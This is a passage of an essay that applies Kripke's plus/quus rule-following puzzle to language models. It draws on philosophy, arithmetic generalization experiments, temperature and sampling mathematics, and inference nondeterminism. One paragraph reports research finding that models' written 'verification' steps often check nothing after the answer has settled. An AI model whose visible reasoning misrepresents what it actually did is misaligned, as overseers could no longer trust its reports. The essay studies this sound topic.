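| Quus | 5 | at least 99% | mostly giving the sum by mistake |
| "Give any answer" | all of them | 0% | none |

Let f be the rule, x the question and y the output. The error model, E, gives the probability of each output when the correct answer is f(x):

$$P(y \mid x) = E(y \mid x, f(x))$$

For any function f, you can set E to match the model's actual probabilities, and the equation will hold. All four rows therefore predict the same outputs, so no sample of answers, however large, could favor one of them.

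Defining slips as rare would eliminate the rows with 98% and 99%, but it would not determine the rule, because the rule with the fewest slips is the one that forbids nothing. Requiring the rule to have a single right answer leads back to the most probable output, which can be a patchwork of several procedures. Slips can also be common. A pupil who misspells "accommodate" nine times out of ten is still trying to write standard English.

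A more promising response limits what slips can look like, for example by requiring them to resemble the right answer. With suitable limits, statisticians can often work out which rule produced the data. The sceptic will then ask what makes those limits true of this model, since someone who thinks the model means quus will propose different ones.

### What counts as a normal situation

Warren dealt with errors by counting only the answers that people stably give in normal situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the sceptic's reply. Suppose Jones is sober, rested and clear-headed, and reliably gives the sum. Jones may mean addition and be answering correctly, or may mean some quus-like function and be consistently making mistakes. To rule out the second possibility, Warren's description of a normal situation would have to guarantee that Jones does not mean quus, or any of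 the infinitely many other functions that differ from addition somewhere. It is hard to see how conditions such as clean air and a clear head could guarantee that. If Warren adds that people in normal situations mean addition by "+", the account becomes circular.

An engineer could define normal situations for a language model without mentioning meaning, for example by requiring greedy decoding, a clearly worded question, and numbers no longer than those in the training data. Under these conditions, a good model may answer 125 every time. The definition excludes the answers 115 and "Thursday", but it doesn't show that they were wrong. The sceptic can still say that the model means quus and that 125 is a consistent mistake.

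Warren could fairly object that this reply assumes the theory is false. If meaning addition consists in having the right dispositions, then nobody with those dispositions could mean quus, and the second description of Jones is not a real possibility. The sceptic would do better to ask Guardo's question of why these dispositions should determine what Jones means when Jones has others too. Answering it requires a reason to treat part of a system's behavior as proper functioning and the rest as interference. For a machine, the natural place to look for that reason is its design.

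### Machines that break down

Kripke considered the suggestion that someone who means addition is like a machine built to add, whose design seems to determine what it does with every pair of numbers. He objected that real machines have gears that slip and wires that melt. According to a chapter in Berger (2012), a physical computer only imperfectly realizes the abstract machine it is supposed to embody. If you define the function by everything the device does, including what it does when a gear slips, the function will not be addition.

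When a machine's gear slips, we discount the results as malfunctions. But the machine's physical makeup doesn't determine that they are malfunctions, because another engineer might have wanted a gear that slips at exactly that point. For that engineer, the machine would be working perfectly. Kripke concluded that a breakdown counts as a breakdown only relative to the program the designer intended.

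Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, recall that early Pentium processors divided certain large numbers incorrectly. The mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered the fault when a program for generating prime numbers gave wrong results. The chips were undamaged and did what their circuits made them do. Their results were errors because the manufacturer had intended the chips to divide.

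### Whether training supplies an intended program

Engineers wrote the code that trains and runs a language model, but nobody wrote a program for addition into it. Training set the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine what it computes.

If you treat the trained network itself as the intended program, a malfunction is something like a memory fault that changes a logit. By this standard, 115 is not an error when a working network gives it a probability of 0.02 and the sampler happens to draw it, because the hardware and the code have both worked as their designers intended.

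The training objective seems a better candidate for fixing a rule, because it at least scores outputs as better or worse. But pretraining scores them against the text, and a probability of 0.02 for 115 may match exactly how often people forget to carry. Later training helps more if a grading program rewards 125 and not 115. Even so, the grader scores only a finite number of sums during training, and some quus-like function would have earned the same reward on all of them. The grader could score other sums too, but it is also a machine and can malfunction. If a bug made it reward 115, we would judge it by what its author intended and say that the grader was faulty, not that the sum had changed.

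A defender of the training objective might compare training with natural selection. A heart's function is to pump blood because pumping helped earlier animals survive, and a failing heart still has that function. Likewise, a network's function may be to give the kinds of answer that training rewarded. This comparison allows for malfunctions without requiring a designer. But those kinds of answer could be sums or quus-like values, because both fit every rewarded answer.

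Developers also write specifications of how a model should behave. If a specification requires accurate arithmetic, 115 is clearly a failure, just as the Pentium's results were errors because of what its manufacturer intended. The requirement covers sums that never appeared in training, because it applies to all sums. But a company could publish the same specification for a model that answers at random, so the specification does not show what the network has learned. If the model writes 115, the developers can tell from the specification that the answer is wrong, but not whether the model slipped while adding or correctly followed a procedure they didn't want.

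Kripke's sceptic would add that the developers' words need a meaning too, and the argument was originally a challenge to the idea that people mean anything definite. Most people reasonably take human meaning for granted when they judge a chatbot's arithmetic, but then they are supplying the standard of correctness, and the probabilities only show how well the model meets it.

### Regularities and corrections

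The philosopher Robert Brandom makes a more general objection to theories that identify rules with regularities in behavior. *Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020) calls it the gerrymandering objection, after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to get a desired result. Any finite record of behavior fits infinitely many regularities, so the record cannot determine which one is the rule.

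For example, the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 fits the formula 2n, where n is the position in the sequence. It also fits

$$2n + c(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)(n-4)(n-5)(n-6)(n-7)$$

for any number c, because the added product is zero at each of the first seven positions. If c is 1, the next number is 5,056 instead of 16. You can rule out this formula by observing the eighth number, but a longer product will cause the same trouble at the ninth. Tanswell and Berg add that a random number generator could produce these seven numbers by chance. They would accord with the rule "add 2", but the generator would not be following it.

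You can also choose a rule under which none of a model's outputs are errors. Suppose you ask for 68 + 57 a hundred times, and the model answers 115 on the 14th and 61st occasions, 135 on the 80th, and 125 on all the others. The rule "answer 125, except on the 14th and 61st occasions, when the answer is 115, and the 80th, when it is 135" makes every output correct, so it fits the record better than addition does.

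A model's output distribution covers more than any record of its outputs, because it includes how the model would respond to inputs nobody has tried. According to *Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom*, adding facts about what would happen makes a regularity more robust but still doesn't specify when someone has violated the norm.

Brandom's own proposal is that a practice contains a rule when people respond to departures from a regularity with sanctions, such as correction. This would explain why "could of" is a mistake and dropping the t in "west side" is not, since teachers correct only the first.

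Kripke's communal answer also appeals to other people. On this view, no fact about Jones makes it true that Jones means addition, but we are entitled to say so when Jones's answers agree with ours often enough, especially on simple sums, and the wrong ones are not bizarre. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that people would want such a practice because, when you are buying five apples, it helps to know which grocers count as you do.

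Barman and colleagues doubt that this helps with language models. They argue that a speaker is held to a rule by an ongoing practice, whereas a model under test is only compared with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of cases and past judgments about them. They are right about benchmarks, but users also correct chatbots during conversations, and developers can use those corrections in further training. Their stronger point is that a practice can determine which answers are correct without explaining what ability produces them. The communal answer can therefore show that 115 is wrong, but not why the model gave it.

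The communal answer also has difficulties. People have made only a finite number of corrections, and those corrections also fit many regularities. Even if teachers have marked every dropped carry wrong so far, that record fits a standard on which dropping carries becomes correct for numbers larger than any pupil has met. Teachers can also correct people wrongly. Lane argues that the communal answer, like Warren's, takes for granted what counts as two people giving the same response. Kripke warned against reading the communal answer as a theory on which the right answer is whatever nearly everyone would give, because that would be a dispositional theory about a group, with some of the same problems.

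### The most natural continuation

The most appealing replies to the sceptic start from the thought that quus, unlike plus, is a strange function. David Lewis defended this thought in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). He said that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, while "quadding" means doing something different. Nothing in an ordinary person amounts to an intention to do different things in different cases, so the person intends to add.

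Lewis supported this with the theory that some properties are objectively more natural than others. As Alexander Miller explains in *Symposium on James R. Shaw's Wittgenstein on Rules* (Bangu, Shaw and colleagues, 2025), a property is more natural the shorter its definition in terms of the fundamental properties of physics. Having a certain electric charge is perfectly natural. Adding is less natural, and quadding is "worse by a disjunction" than adding because its definition needs an extra "or". When a person's behavior fits both, the more natural one is the better candidate for what they mean.

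Paul Boghossian replies that no obvious notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Other critics object that people know what they mean by "+" without inferring it from facts about naturalness, and that listeners normally take their word for it. This second objection has little force for language models, because researchers can ask which rule a model follows without assuming that the model has any special knowledge of it. Lewis's reply may therefore work better for models than for people.

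James Shaw's *Wittgenstein on Rules* (2023) offers a version without the metaphysics. Shaw says that we mean addition because it is "the most regular and uniform continuation of the clearly good applications we make". If your past sums go up to 56 + 56 = 112, answering 113 to 57 + 56 continues the pattern, and answering 5 breaks it. Shaw relies on a schoolchild's everyday notion of regularity. He argues that this notion doesn't assume any facts about meaning, because the tides would be regular even if people had never existed.

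In the symposium, Hannah Ginsborg imagines the sceptic replying that perhaps you meant the most *quuniform* continuation, which is uniform for numbers below 57 and gives 5 after that. Shaw can answer that uniformity only has to make it true that you meant addition, and doesn't have to justify your answer to a doubter. Ginsborg thinks that without a demand for justification there would be no sceptical problem. Oskari Kuusela objects that what counts as going on in the same way depends on the rule, so it can't determine the rule. Wittgenstein's example was a pupil who, told to add 2, writes 1000, 1004, 1008 and sincerely believes this continues the series in the same way. Olivia Sultanescu, who reviewed *Wittgenstein on Rules* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, argues that Shaw treats a person's past answers as already picking out part of a function. In that case the answers already have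 some meaning, and Shaw has begged the question.

Shaw's formula is hard to apply to a language model because it relies on "clearly good applications". You have to separate the good answers from the bad ones before you can find the most uniform continuation of the good ones. With people, Shaw can rely on signs such as approval, disapproval and frustration, but a list of probabilities contains no such signs. If you include all the model's answers in the proportions in which it gives them, the most uniform continuation is to keep answering 115 to 68 + 57 in 2% of cases. Shaw's reply therefore helps to extend a standard to new sums, but someone else has to decide which of the model's existing answers met it.

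### A preference for simpler hypotheses

Statisticians have their own reason to prefer plus to quus. By Bayes' theorem, the odds between two hypotheses after you have seen some answers are

$$\frac{P(\text{plus} \mid \text{answers})}{P(\text{quus} \mid \text{answers})} = \frac{P(\text{answers} \mid \text{plus})}{P(\text{answers} \mid \text{quus})} \times \frac{P(\text{plus})}{P(\text{quus})}$$

If each hypothesis comes with an error model that reproduces the actual probabilities, the first fraction on the right is 1, so the answers never change the odds you started with. A common approach to setting those odds halves a hypothesis's starting probability for every extra bit needed to describe it. If quus and its error model take 20 more bits to describe than addition and its error model, addition starts out about a million times as probable and remains so. The rule with exceptions for the 14th,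 61st and 80th occasions also gets a lower starting probability, because each exception makes the rule longer.

This is a sensible way to predict what a model will do, but which hypothesis is simpler depends on the language you use to describe them. A model might be trained only on sums like 23 + 45, in which no column reaches 10. Addition and adding without carrying give the same answers to these sums. If you describe the rules as procedures for columns of digits, adding without carrying is simpler because it has one fewer step. If you describe them in terms of counting, addition is simpler because you start at one number and count on by the other. You would need to know which description suits the network to say which rule it had probably learned.

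Kripke objected to simplicity for a different reason. It can help you choose between two hypotheses about some fact, but the sceptic denies that there is any fact for the hypotheses to be about. This objection is weaker against hypotheses about a network's mechanism, because there is certainly a fact about whether the network computes carries. But a hypothesis about the mechanism does not by itself make any of the network's outputs mistakes, as the example of the slipping gear showed.

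The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a reading of Lewis that would avoid Kripke's objection, on which the best theory of people's behavior makes it true that they mean one thing and not another, rather than merely being evidence of it. For a language model, the best theory might well be that it adds but slips 3% of the time, since addition is simple and the misfit is small. Lewis's followers would still have to say how much misfit is acceptable in exchange for a simpler rule. They would also have trouble with Smith, who always drops the carry, because the theory that Smith adds without carrying is simple and fits perfectly, and it implies that Smith has made no mistakes.

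### Addition beyond the trained length

Barman and colleagues treat a probability distribution as a kind of disposition and repeat the sceptic's question about it: how do you know that it is a disposition to plus and not to quus? In their addition experiments, they trained small models on 50,000 sums with numbers up to a fixed length. They then tested the models on new sums, using greedy decoding and counting only exact answers as correct.

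| Model and method | Longest numbers in training | Accuracy up to that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, ordinary text | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B, ordinary text | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, ordinary text | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, with added numerical information | 20 digits | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
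| Qwen3-0.6B, with digit columns labeled | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

They describe the collapse as what "the plus/quus problem predicts", but no prediction about anyone's answers follows from Kripke's argument, and the sceptic fully expects you to answer 125. The collapse is useful evidence about what these networks learned, but it neither supports nor weakens the argument.

People's dispositions are finite too, because some numbers are too long for anyone to read in a lifetime. Simon Blackburn replies to the sceptic that a fragile glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. Perhaps you are similarly disposed to give the sum of numbers you could never reach. Boghossian answers that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri without changing, whereas you would need something like a brain the size of the universe to add the largest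 numbers. With a brain like that you might also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but this doesn't show that you have the potential to be world champion. Kripke observed that nobody knows what a person with a vastly enlarged brain would do. They might go insane, or start to follow a quus-like rule.

With people, these are thought experiments, but Barman and colleagues ran a modest version on real networks. They kept the networks the same size and made the numbers a few digits longer. In the models trained on ordinary text, success at the trained lengths mostly did not carry over to the longer numbers. You therefore can't assume, as Blackburn's reply would require, that a network's behavior on short sums extends to long ones.

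The three Qwen versions in the table all learned from sums of up to 20 digits, but they generalized very differently to longer sums. Labeling the columns showed the network only which digits lined up, not how to carry, yet accuracy on the longest sums rose from zero to 34%. How a network handles sums beyond its training examples therefore depends partly on how it represents numbers, although the rule for addition gives the same answer under any representation.

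In another experiment, the researchers prompted larger models with the rule for adding two numbers one digit at a time and asked them to record every step. Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums right but only 39% of 35-digit sums, and Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82% to 0%. Even with five digits, only 24 of Qwen's 90 correct answers came with a correct record of the steps.

Kripke considered the reply that people learn a general instruction for addition, not just a list of examples. The sceptic answers that you can interpret the instruction in a deviant way too. If it tells you to count two heaps of marbles together, perhaps by "count" you have always meant *quount*. The models' difficulties probably had a more ordinary cause. They may have lost track of the steps, or reached the sum another way and recorded the steps badly. These were not leading models by late 2026, and they had no calculator,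 so the results are a poor guide to how well the best systems can add.

### Whether perfect reliability would be enough

Tanswell and Berg imagine a future language model that meets any chosen standard of reliability for writing mathematical proofs, such as a perfect score on every test. They argue that its output alone would still not give mathematicians proper mathematical justification for a theorem. The model learned from finitely many examples, so it may have picked up a concept that differs from ours in some case nobody has checked. For example, it might treat 2 + 2 as 4 everywhere except on the 1,389th line of a proof, where it gives 5.

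They assume that language models follow no rules at all, and their point is about what we can know. They compare the model to the Miller–Rabin test, a quick method of checking whether a large number is prime. The test's chance of giving a false result can be lower than the chance of a mistake in an ordinary proof, but mathematicians still do not accept it as a proof.

The natural objection is that human mathematicians also learn from finitely many examples. Tanswell and Berg reply that people share a biology and a culture, and that long experience shows deviant concepts to be rare among people and easy to correct. They add that language models already behave in strange and unpredictable ways. But their thought experiment stipulates a model with a perfect record, so they can't use the poor record of present models against it. The difference in biology and culture is still a reason for caution,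 but it doesn't obviously show that no amount of evidence could be enough.

Mathematicians can also check a model's proofs without trusting the model, by having it write them in a formal language that a program called a proof assistant can check. The computer scientist Talia Ringer, whom Tanswell and Berg quote, argues that a language model's unreliability does not matter when it writes formal proofs of theorems that people have already stated, because the proof assistant's core, or kernel, checks the result. If the model used a deviant concept of addition on line 1,389, the kernel would reject the proof.

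Tanswell and Berg answer that a language model may also have to translate an ordinary proof into the formal language, and could do so incorrectly. This is a problem when the model translates the statement of the theorem, because the kernel might then approve a proof of something else. It is much less of a problem in the case Ringer describes, where people have stated the theorem themselves. Any formal proof that the kernel accepts will then do, even if it is a poor translation of the original.

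The kernel is a machine, so Kripke's point about breakdowns applies to it too. But its programmers wrote down the rules of inference they intended it to apply, so they can call any departure a fault. The network that wrote the proof got its weights from training, and no one wrote down a procedure it was meant to carry out.

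## Temperature, and whether an unlucky draw is a slip

Suppose a model gives the correct answer, 125, a probability of 0.97 but writes 115. The obvious explanation is that the sampler, the software that draws each token, happened to pick an unlikely one. On this account, 115 is a slip whose cause lies outside the network. Temperature controls how likely such draws are.

### What temperature changes

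The software divides every logit by the temperature T before it applies softmax. Because $e^{z/T}$ equals $(e^z)^{1/T}$, this has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1:

$$P_T(v) = \frac{P(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_u P(u)^{1/T}}$$

At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At any other temperature, a token that was r times as probable as another becomes $r^{1/T}$ times as probable. The tokens stay in the same order of probability, because raising positive numbers to the same positive power preserves their order.

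Suppose 125 and 115 are single tokens with probabilities of 97% and 3%, so the odds are about 32 to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds to about 1,045 to 1, making the split 99.9% to 0.1%. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the original odds, making the split 85% to 15%.

The model that adds correctly 60% of the time and adds without carrying the other 40% gives 125 odds of only 1.5 to 1 over 115. At T = 0.1 the odds become $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, and the split is 98% to 2%. Those outputs alone would look like the work of a model that had one rule and rarely slipped. Even a 51/49 split becomes 98/2 at T = 0.01. Steady output at low temperature is therefore no evidence of a single rule. It shows which answer is more probable, but to find out by how much, you need the original probabilities or samples drawn at T = 1.

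Frequent errors at high temperature are equally poor evidence that a model lacks a rule. Suppose the right token has a probability of 97% and 100,000 other tokens share the remaining 3% equally. At T = 2, each of the other tokens is still very improbable, but together they have 98% of the probability.

The formula does not work at T = 0, because it would divide by zero. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that software offering this setting usually switches to greedy decoding. Greedy decoding matches the formula's limit as T approaches zero, except when tokens tie for first place. The formula then splits the probability equally between them, whereas greedy decoding always picks the same one, typically whichever comes first in the vocabulary.

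### Cooling tokens and cooling texts

You might expect a low temperature to favor the texts that the model considers most probable as a whole. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call this a common misconception. To cool whole texts, you would raise the probability of each complete text to the power 1/T and rescale once. Ordinary temperature rescales at every token, and the amount depends on the text so far. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the probability of a text x under token-by-token cooling as

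$$r(x) = \frac{p(x)^{1/T}}{\prod_t Z_t(x_{<t})}$$

where $Z_t$ is the sum that step t divides by. When T is below 1, this sum is close to 1 if the next token is nearly certain, and small if many tokens are about equally likely. Dividing by a small number raises the result, so token-by-token cooling is much kinder to texts that pass through points of uncertainty. According to *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026), the two methods agree exactly only on the last token, when there is no future text left to consider.

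The earlier example with three first tokens shows how much this can matter. There, A led to ten different wrong answers, B to ten wordings of 125, and C to a single text with the answer 115. If one further token settles which of the ten texts follows, cooling to T = 0.5 has these effects:

| What you cool | 125 | 115 | The ten other numbers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.0% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
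| Each token | 35.5% | 18.1% | 46.4% |
| Whole texts | 13.5% | 68.9% | 17.6% |
| Final answers | 60.9% | 31.1% | 8.0% |

Turning down an ordinary chatbot's temperature corresponds to the second row. This hardly raises the probability of 125 here, and still lower temperatures would reduce it, because A would get nearly all the probability at the first step. So even the claim that low temperature shows which answer is most probable holds only when a single token decides the answer.

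### Why outputs vary at temperature zero

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, yet the same question can still get different replies. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, points out that commercial language models are not deterministic even at temperature 0. The company's researchers sent one request 1,000 times to a large Qwen3 model and got 80 different replies, according to *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*. All 80 were identical for the first 102 tokens.

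The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them affects the result. If you add 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtract $10^{20}$, you get 0, because the 0.1 was too small to register. If you subtract $10^{20}$ from itself first and then add 0.1, you get 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions inside the network. The batch size varies with the load on the server, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025). Your reply may therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

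These differences are tiny, so they change the output only when two tokens are almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small Qwen model on the same text alone and in a batch of 32, and found that its top choice changed at 62 of 32,640 steps. At all 62, the logits of the top two tokens were less than 0.05 apart, which corresponds to a split of about 51 to 49 if the other tokens have negligible probability. When they ran the text alone twice, no choices changed. In a coarser number format, the typical gap where the choice changed was 0.125, or about 53 to 47, while 32-bit numbers produced no changes.

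A 97/3 split is a gap of about 3.5 logits, so floating-point rounding would not turn 125 into 115. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding effects were negligible for token probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. But a long answer contains many close choices of wording, and a change in one of them may change the rest of the text. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B produced the same greedy text for one prompt when the prompt was run alone and in batches of 32 and 128, but in a batch of 8 the text differed from the 58th token onward.

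If a model gets a sum wrong only when the server is busy, the error still reflects something about the network. Server load could change the answer only because the network had given a wrong token almost the same probability as the right one. At higher temperatures, the random draw also raises the question of whether to blame the network or the circumstances, and it can change the answer in far more cases than near-ties.

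### Katzir's argument that every failure is a failure of knowledge

Linguists explain many human errors by separating competence from performance. The sentence "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died" is grammatical, but most people struggle to understand it. It means that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the mouse, and the mouse died. The usual explanation is that people know how to put one clause inside another, but their working memory cannot hold three unfinished clauses at once. Their difficulty varies with noise and lack of sleep, and they often succeed with more time.

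Katzir, who also argued that language models cannot tell likely sentences from grammatical ones, holds that they have no such gap. Their behavior directly reflects their competence, so when they fail, "it is their competence that is at fault." If a model misreads a sentence like the one about the mouse, the cause is flawed knowledge of the construction rather than a shortage of memory or time. On this view, 115 could never be a slip by a model that knew how to add.

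Katzir illustrated the point by asking GPT-3.5 what the mouse and the cat did in "The mouse that the cat that the dog painted taught sang." (The mouse sang, and the cat taught it.) GPT-3.5 replied that the sentence was ambiguous and made no sense. When Katzir told it to "think a bit longer", it apologized and gave the same answer. Katzir had to use GPT-3.5 because GPT-4 generally interpreted such sentences correctly. The argument extends to slips in agreement, such as "The key to the cabinets are". People often correct these when they reread what they wrote, and Katzir expects that a model would not.

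The exchange is a poor test of whether time helps. A network does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, even when it is told to think longer. To do more computation before it answers, it has to write more tokens first, but GPT-3.5 gave its second verdict right after an apology. A better test of the general claim would give the same network more computation before it answers.

### The sampler as a source of noise

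One reply to Katzir is that randomly drawing a token creates a gap between what a model has learned and what it outputs. Hydari and Iqbal point out that, under controlled conditions, the same weights and text always produce the same probabilities, and randomness enters only when the sampler picks a token. They therefore call it imprecise to describe such a model as inherently stochastic.

The sampler usually draws a number between 0 and 1 and looks up which token's range it falls in. If 125 covers 0 to 0.97 and 115 covers 0.97 to 0.99, a draw of 0.98 produces 115. The number comes from a deterministic program that imitates randomness, so restarting that program from the same point, under the same conditions, will produce 115 again. A draw of 0.5 would have produced 125 from the same weights, so knowledge stored in the weights cannot explain the difference.

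Karan and Du provide evidence that the choice of sampler can hide a network's abilities. They approximated lowering the temperature of whole texts by repeatedly picking a random point in a draft, rewriting everything after it, and keeping either the new version or the old one by a rule that favors more probable texts. On a set of mathematics problems, base models using this sampler nearly matched versions trained by reinforcement learning, and they beat those versions on some other tasks, including writing code. Karan and Du had not changed the base models' weights or told the sampler which answers were right, so at least some of the base models' failures under ordinary sampling were due to the sampler rather than the weights.

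Still, this is not quite the gap that Katzir says is missing. People do better when they reread a sentence, but a model that simply draws again is right 97% of the time on both draws. To gain from extra draws, a system needs a way to choose among them, such as a majority vote or Karan and Du's comparison of probabilities. So an unlucky draw can explain how a model fails at something its weights support, but it does not show that the model can recover by working longer.

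### Models that work longer

Models that write out their reasoning come closer to a fair test of Katzir's claim. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for ProsQA, a set of planning puzzles that require following chains of links between invented categories. Accuracy was close to zero when models answered directly and above 94% when they reasoned in writing first. The main experiments used greedy decoding, so lucky draws don't explain the difference. On these puzzles, at least, models with the same weights were far more accurate when they had extra room to work.

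The near-zero score probably exaggerates the effect. ProsQA questions offer a choice of two categories, so guessing would be right about half the time. A score far below that suggests that the scoring rejected many direct answers because of their form. But even compared with guessing, a rise to 94% contradicts the claim that time and resources are of no use.

Katzir could answer that reasoning in writing is a separate skill, so a model may know how to solve a puzzle on paper but not in one step. But people also use paper for long sums, and we don't conclude that they know a different rule for addition when they do. The comparison fits best when the written steps apply the procedure that the direct answer should have followed. If a model answers 115 directly and then gets 125 by counting up one at a time, the second answer is right but doesn't show that the first was a failed attempt at carrying.

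The evidence that models correct their own mistakes is weaker. Li and colleagues estimated how much probability a model's inner layers gave to the right answer at each step of its written reasoning, and compared this with whether the text had stated that answer yet. Of 168,302 mismatches, 5.2% fit a pattern they call silent error correction, in which the two disagree for several steps and then agree again. In one example, a Qwen model's inner layers and text disagreed for three steps and agreed at the next, without the text mentioning any mistake. An unspoken correction would produce this pattern, but the pattern is only indirect evidence of one.

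A much larger share, 58%, came from text that a model wrote after its answer had apparently settled. In the 314 such steps that Li and colleagues examined, the answer never changed, even when the text appeared to be checking it. Replacing one of these steps with text from another problem left accuracy almost unchanged. So a model that writes "let me verify" may not be verifying anything, and visible checking is poor evidence that it checks its answers against a rule. The results on direct and written answers are better evidence, because they measure whether the extra work helped.

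### An improbable error that the weights compute

Bad luck is also a weak excuse because the network set the probability of 115 at 2%, and the sampler only determined which draws produced it. A fair sampler adds no tendency to drop carries. If the network had given 115 a probability of $10^{-22}$, the same sampler would almost never have produced it.

A faulty sampler that replaced 3% of all tokens with random ones would spoil the output of any network, however well the network added. Its errors would have nothing to do with arithmetic and would come entirely from outside the network. An ordinary sampler at T = 1 only draws tokens according to the probabilities the network gives it, so it seems wrong to attribute the result to the sampler.

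When a person slips by forgetting to carry, something happens in their head that did not happen when they got the sum right. But when a model answers 68 + 57 in a single token, the network performs the same computation whether the sampler then draws 125 or 115. It computes a probability of 0.02 for 115 every time, so examining every number inside the network would not show which answer was drawn.

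This changes once a model writes several tokens, because each draw becomes part of the text the network reads next. Suppose a model works through the sum step by step and draws "8 + 7 = 16" by bad luck. It may then write down the 6, carry the 1 correctly and arrive at 126. The final answer is wrong, but every step after the first is right given what came before, so the model has made only one slip. Researchers can check whether the wrong answer came from that one draw by returning to the step before it and letting the model continue from there many times.

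The network's part in the error doesn't show that the model lacks a procedure for addition. People's memory limits are also inside their heads, and linguists still count them as limits on performance. Similarly, a network's weights may contain both a procedure for addition and whatever makes that procedure unreliable. The noisy carry estimates that Wen and colleagues described in Qwen3-4B look like an example. Katzir treats everything in the weights as competence, and that step of the argument most needs defending.

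The 0.02 might also express uncertainty. A network that cannot determine whether to carry may reasonably give 115 some probability, just as a forecaster gives rain a 2% chance. A person who is 98% sure the answer is 125 says 125 every time, but sampling from the model produces a different answer once in fifty times. Sampling can therefore turn reasonable uncertainty into a wrong answer. Greedy decoding would prevent that error without adding any information to the model. You cannot tell from the probability alone whether it reflects uncertainty, a faulty carry, a second procedure or an estimate of how often people get the sum wrong.

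### What temperature sweeps have found

In a temperature sweep, researchers run the same model on the same problems at several temperatures. The weights stay fixed, so any change in accuracy must come from how the software selects tokens. The results differ widely.

| Model | Task | Greedy decoding | With sampling | Sampling temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | Formulas passed on as word problems | 35.7% | 13.9% | 1 |
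| Mixtral-8x7B | Short arithmetic problems | 30.4% | 30.3% | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Short arithmetic problems | 11.7% | 12.1% | 1 |
| OLMoE-7B (base model) | Short arithmetic problems | 5.8% | 3.8% | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics problems | 66.7% | 60.0% | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | ProsQA | 95.0% | 97.2% | 0.6 |

The first row comes from *The Communication Bottleneck* (Suau, Ferrando and colleagues, 2026). A model turns a formula such as (A + B) × C into a short story without mathematical symbols, and a model then has to recover the formula from the story alone. Accuracy stayed fairly steady up to T = 0.4, where it was 30.7%, and then dropped steeply. Accuracy on formulas with two levels of nesting stayed between 53% and 63% across the whole temperature range, but on those with five levels it fell from 34.6% to 12.7%. You would expect this if each extra level gave sampling another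 chance to introduce an error, although the full set contains only 15 two-level formulas.

A filter also rejected stories that contained mathematical symbols, and the share that passed fell from 89.6% to 70.5%. If rejected stories count as failures, as they do in Suau and colleagues' main experiments, the extra rejections alone would have lowered accuracy only to about 28%. Most of the fall in accuracy therefore came from stories that passed the filter but lost the formula. The sweep shows that unlucky draws can cause a large share of a model's errors, but they do not cause all of them, because Phi-4 failed on nearly two-thirds of the formulas even with no random draw.

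The three rows on short arithmetic come from *Reliability Under Randomness* (Grover, 2025), which used 240 problems such as (45 − 12) × 3 + 7. For Mixtral and Qwen, sampling made almost no difference. Grover suggests that training to follow instructions protects a model from the effects of temperature by concentrating its probability on one answer, so that the sampler rarely picks another. But, as Grover acknowledges, the only base model in the comparison was also built differently from Qwen and used far fewer of its parameters for each token than Mixtral did. The scoring took the first whole number in each reply as the answer, so a model that restated the problem before solving it would have been marked wrong, which may help explain the low scores.

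Equal accuracy doesn't show that the draw had no effect on individual answers, either. A model might give the right answer a probability of 0.6 on one problem, and on another give the right answer 0.4 and a single wrong answer 0.6. Greedy decoding gets the first right and the second wrong every time, for an accuracy of 50%. Sampling at T = 1 also averages 50%, but the answers to both problems now vary between runs. Grover measured how much overall accuracy varied between runs, which would not reveal these changes in individual answers.

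Li and colleagues measured agreement on individual problems, drawing three samples for each of 60 problems at T = 0.6. Llama's accuracy on mathematics was only about 7 points lower than with greedy decoding, but its three answers agreed on just 75% of the problems. The DeepSeek model's answers agreed on 93% of the ProsQA problems. The DeepSeek model may have been more certain from the start, or it may have recovered from unlucky draws as it reasoned, but the sweep can't distinguish between these explanations.

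*Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 29 models and provides the clearest case of failure caused by the sampler. In one experiment, Qwen3.5-9B had to fix 100 reported faults in real software by running commands and editing files. At T = 1 it fixed between 33 and 37 of them under every sampling method. At T = 2 it fixed none with top-p sampling and 51 with top-nσ sampling.

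In the ten-model writing test, top-p typically needed 2 tokens to reach its threshold at T = 1 but about 90,000 at T = 2, where the probabilities are much flatter. Top-nσ instead keeps only tokens whose logits lie within a set number of standard deviations of the highest logit. Dividing the logits by T scales the gaps and the standard deviation equally, so temperature never changes which tokens top-nσ keeps. It typically kept one, which made it close to greedy decoding.

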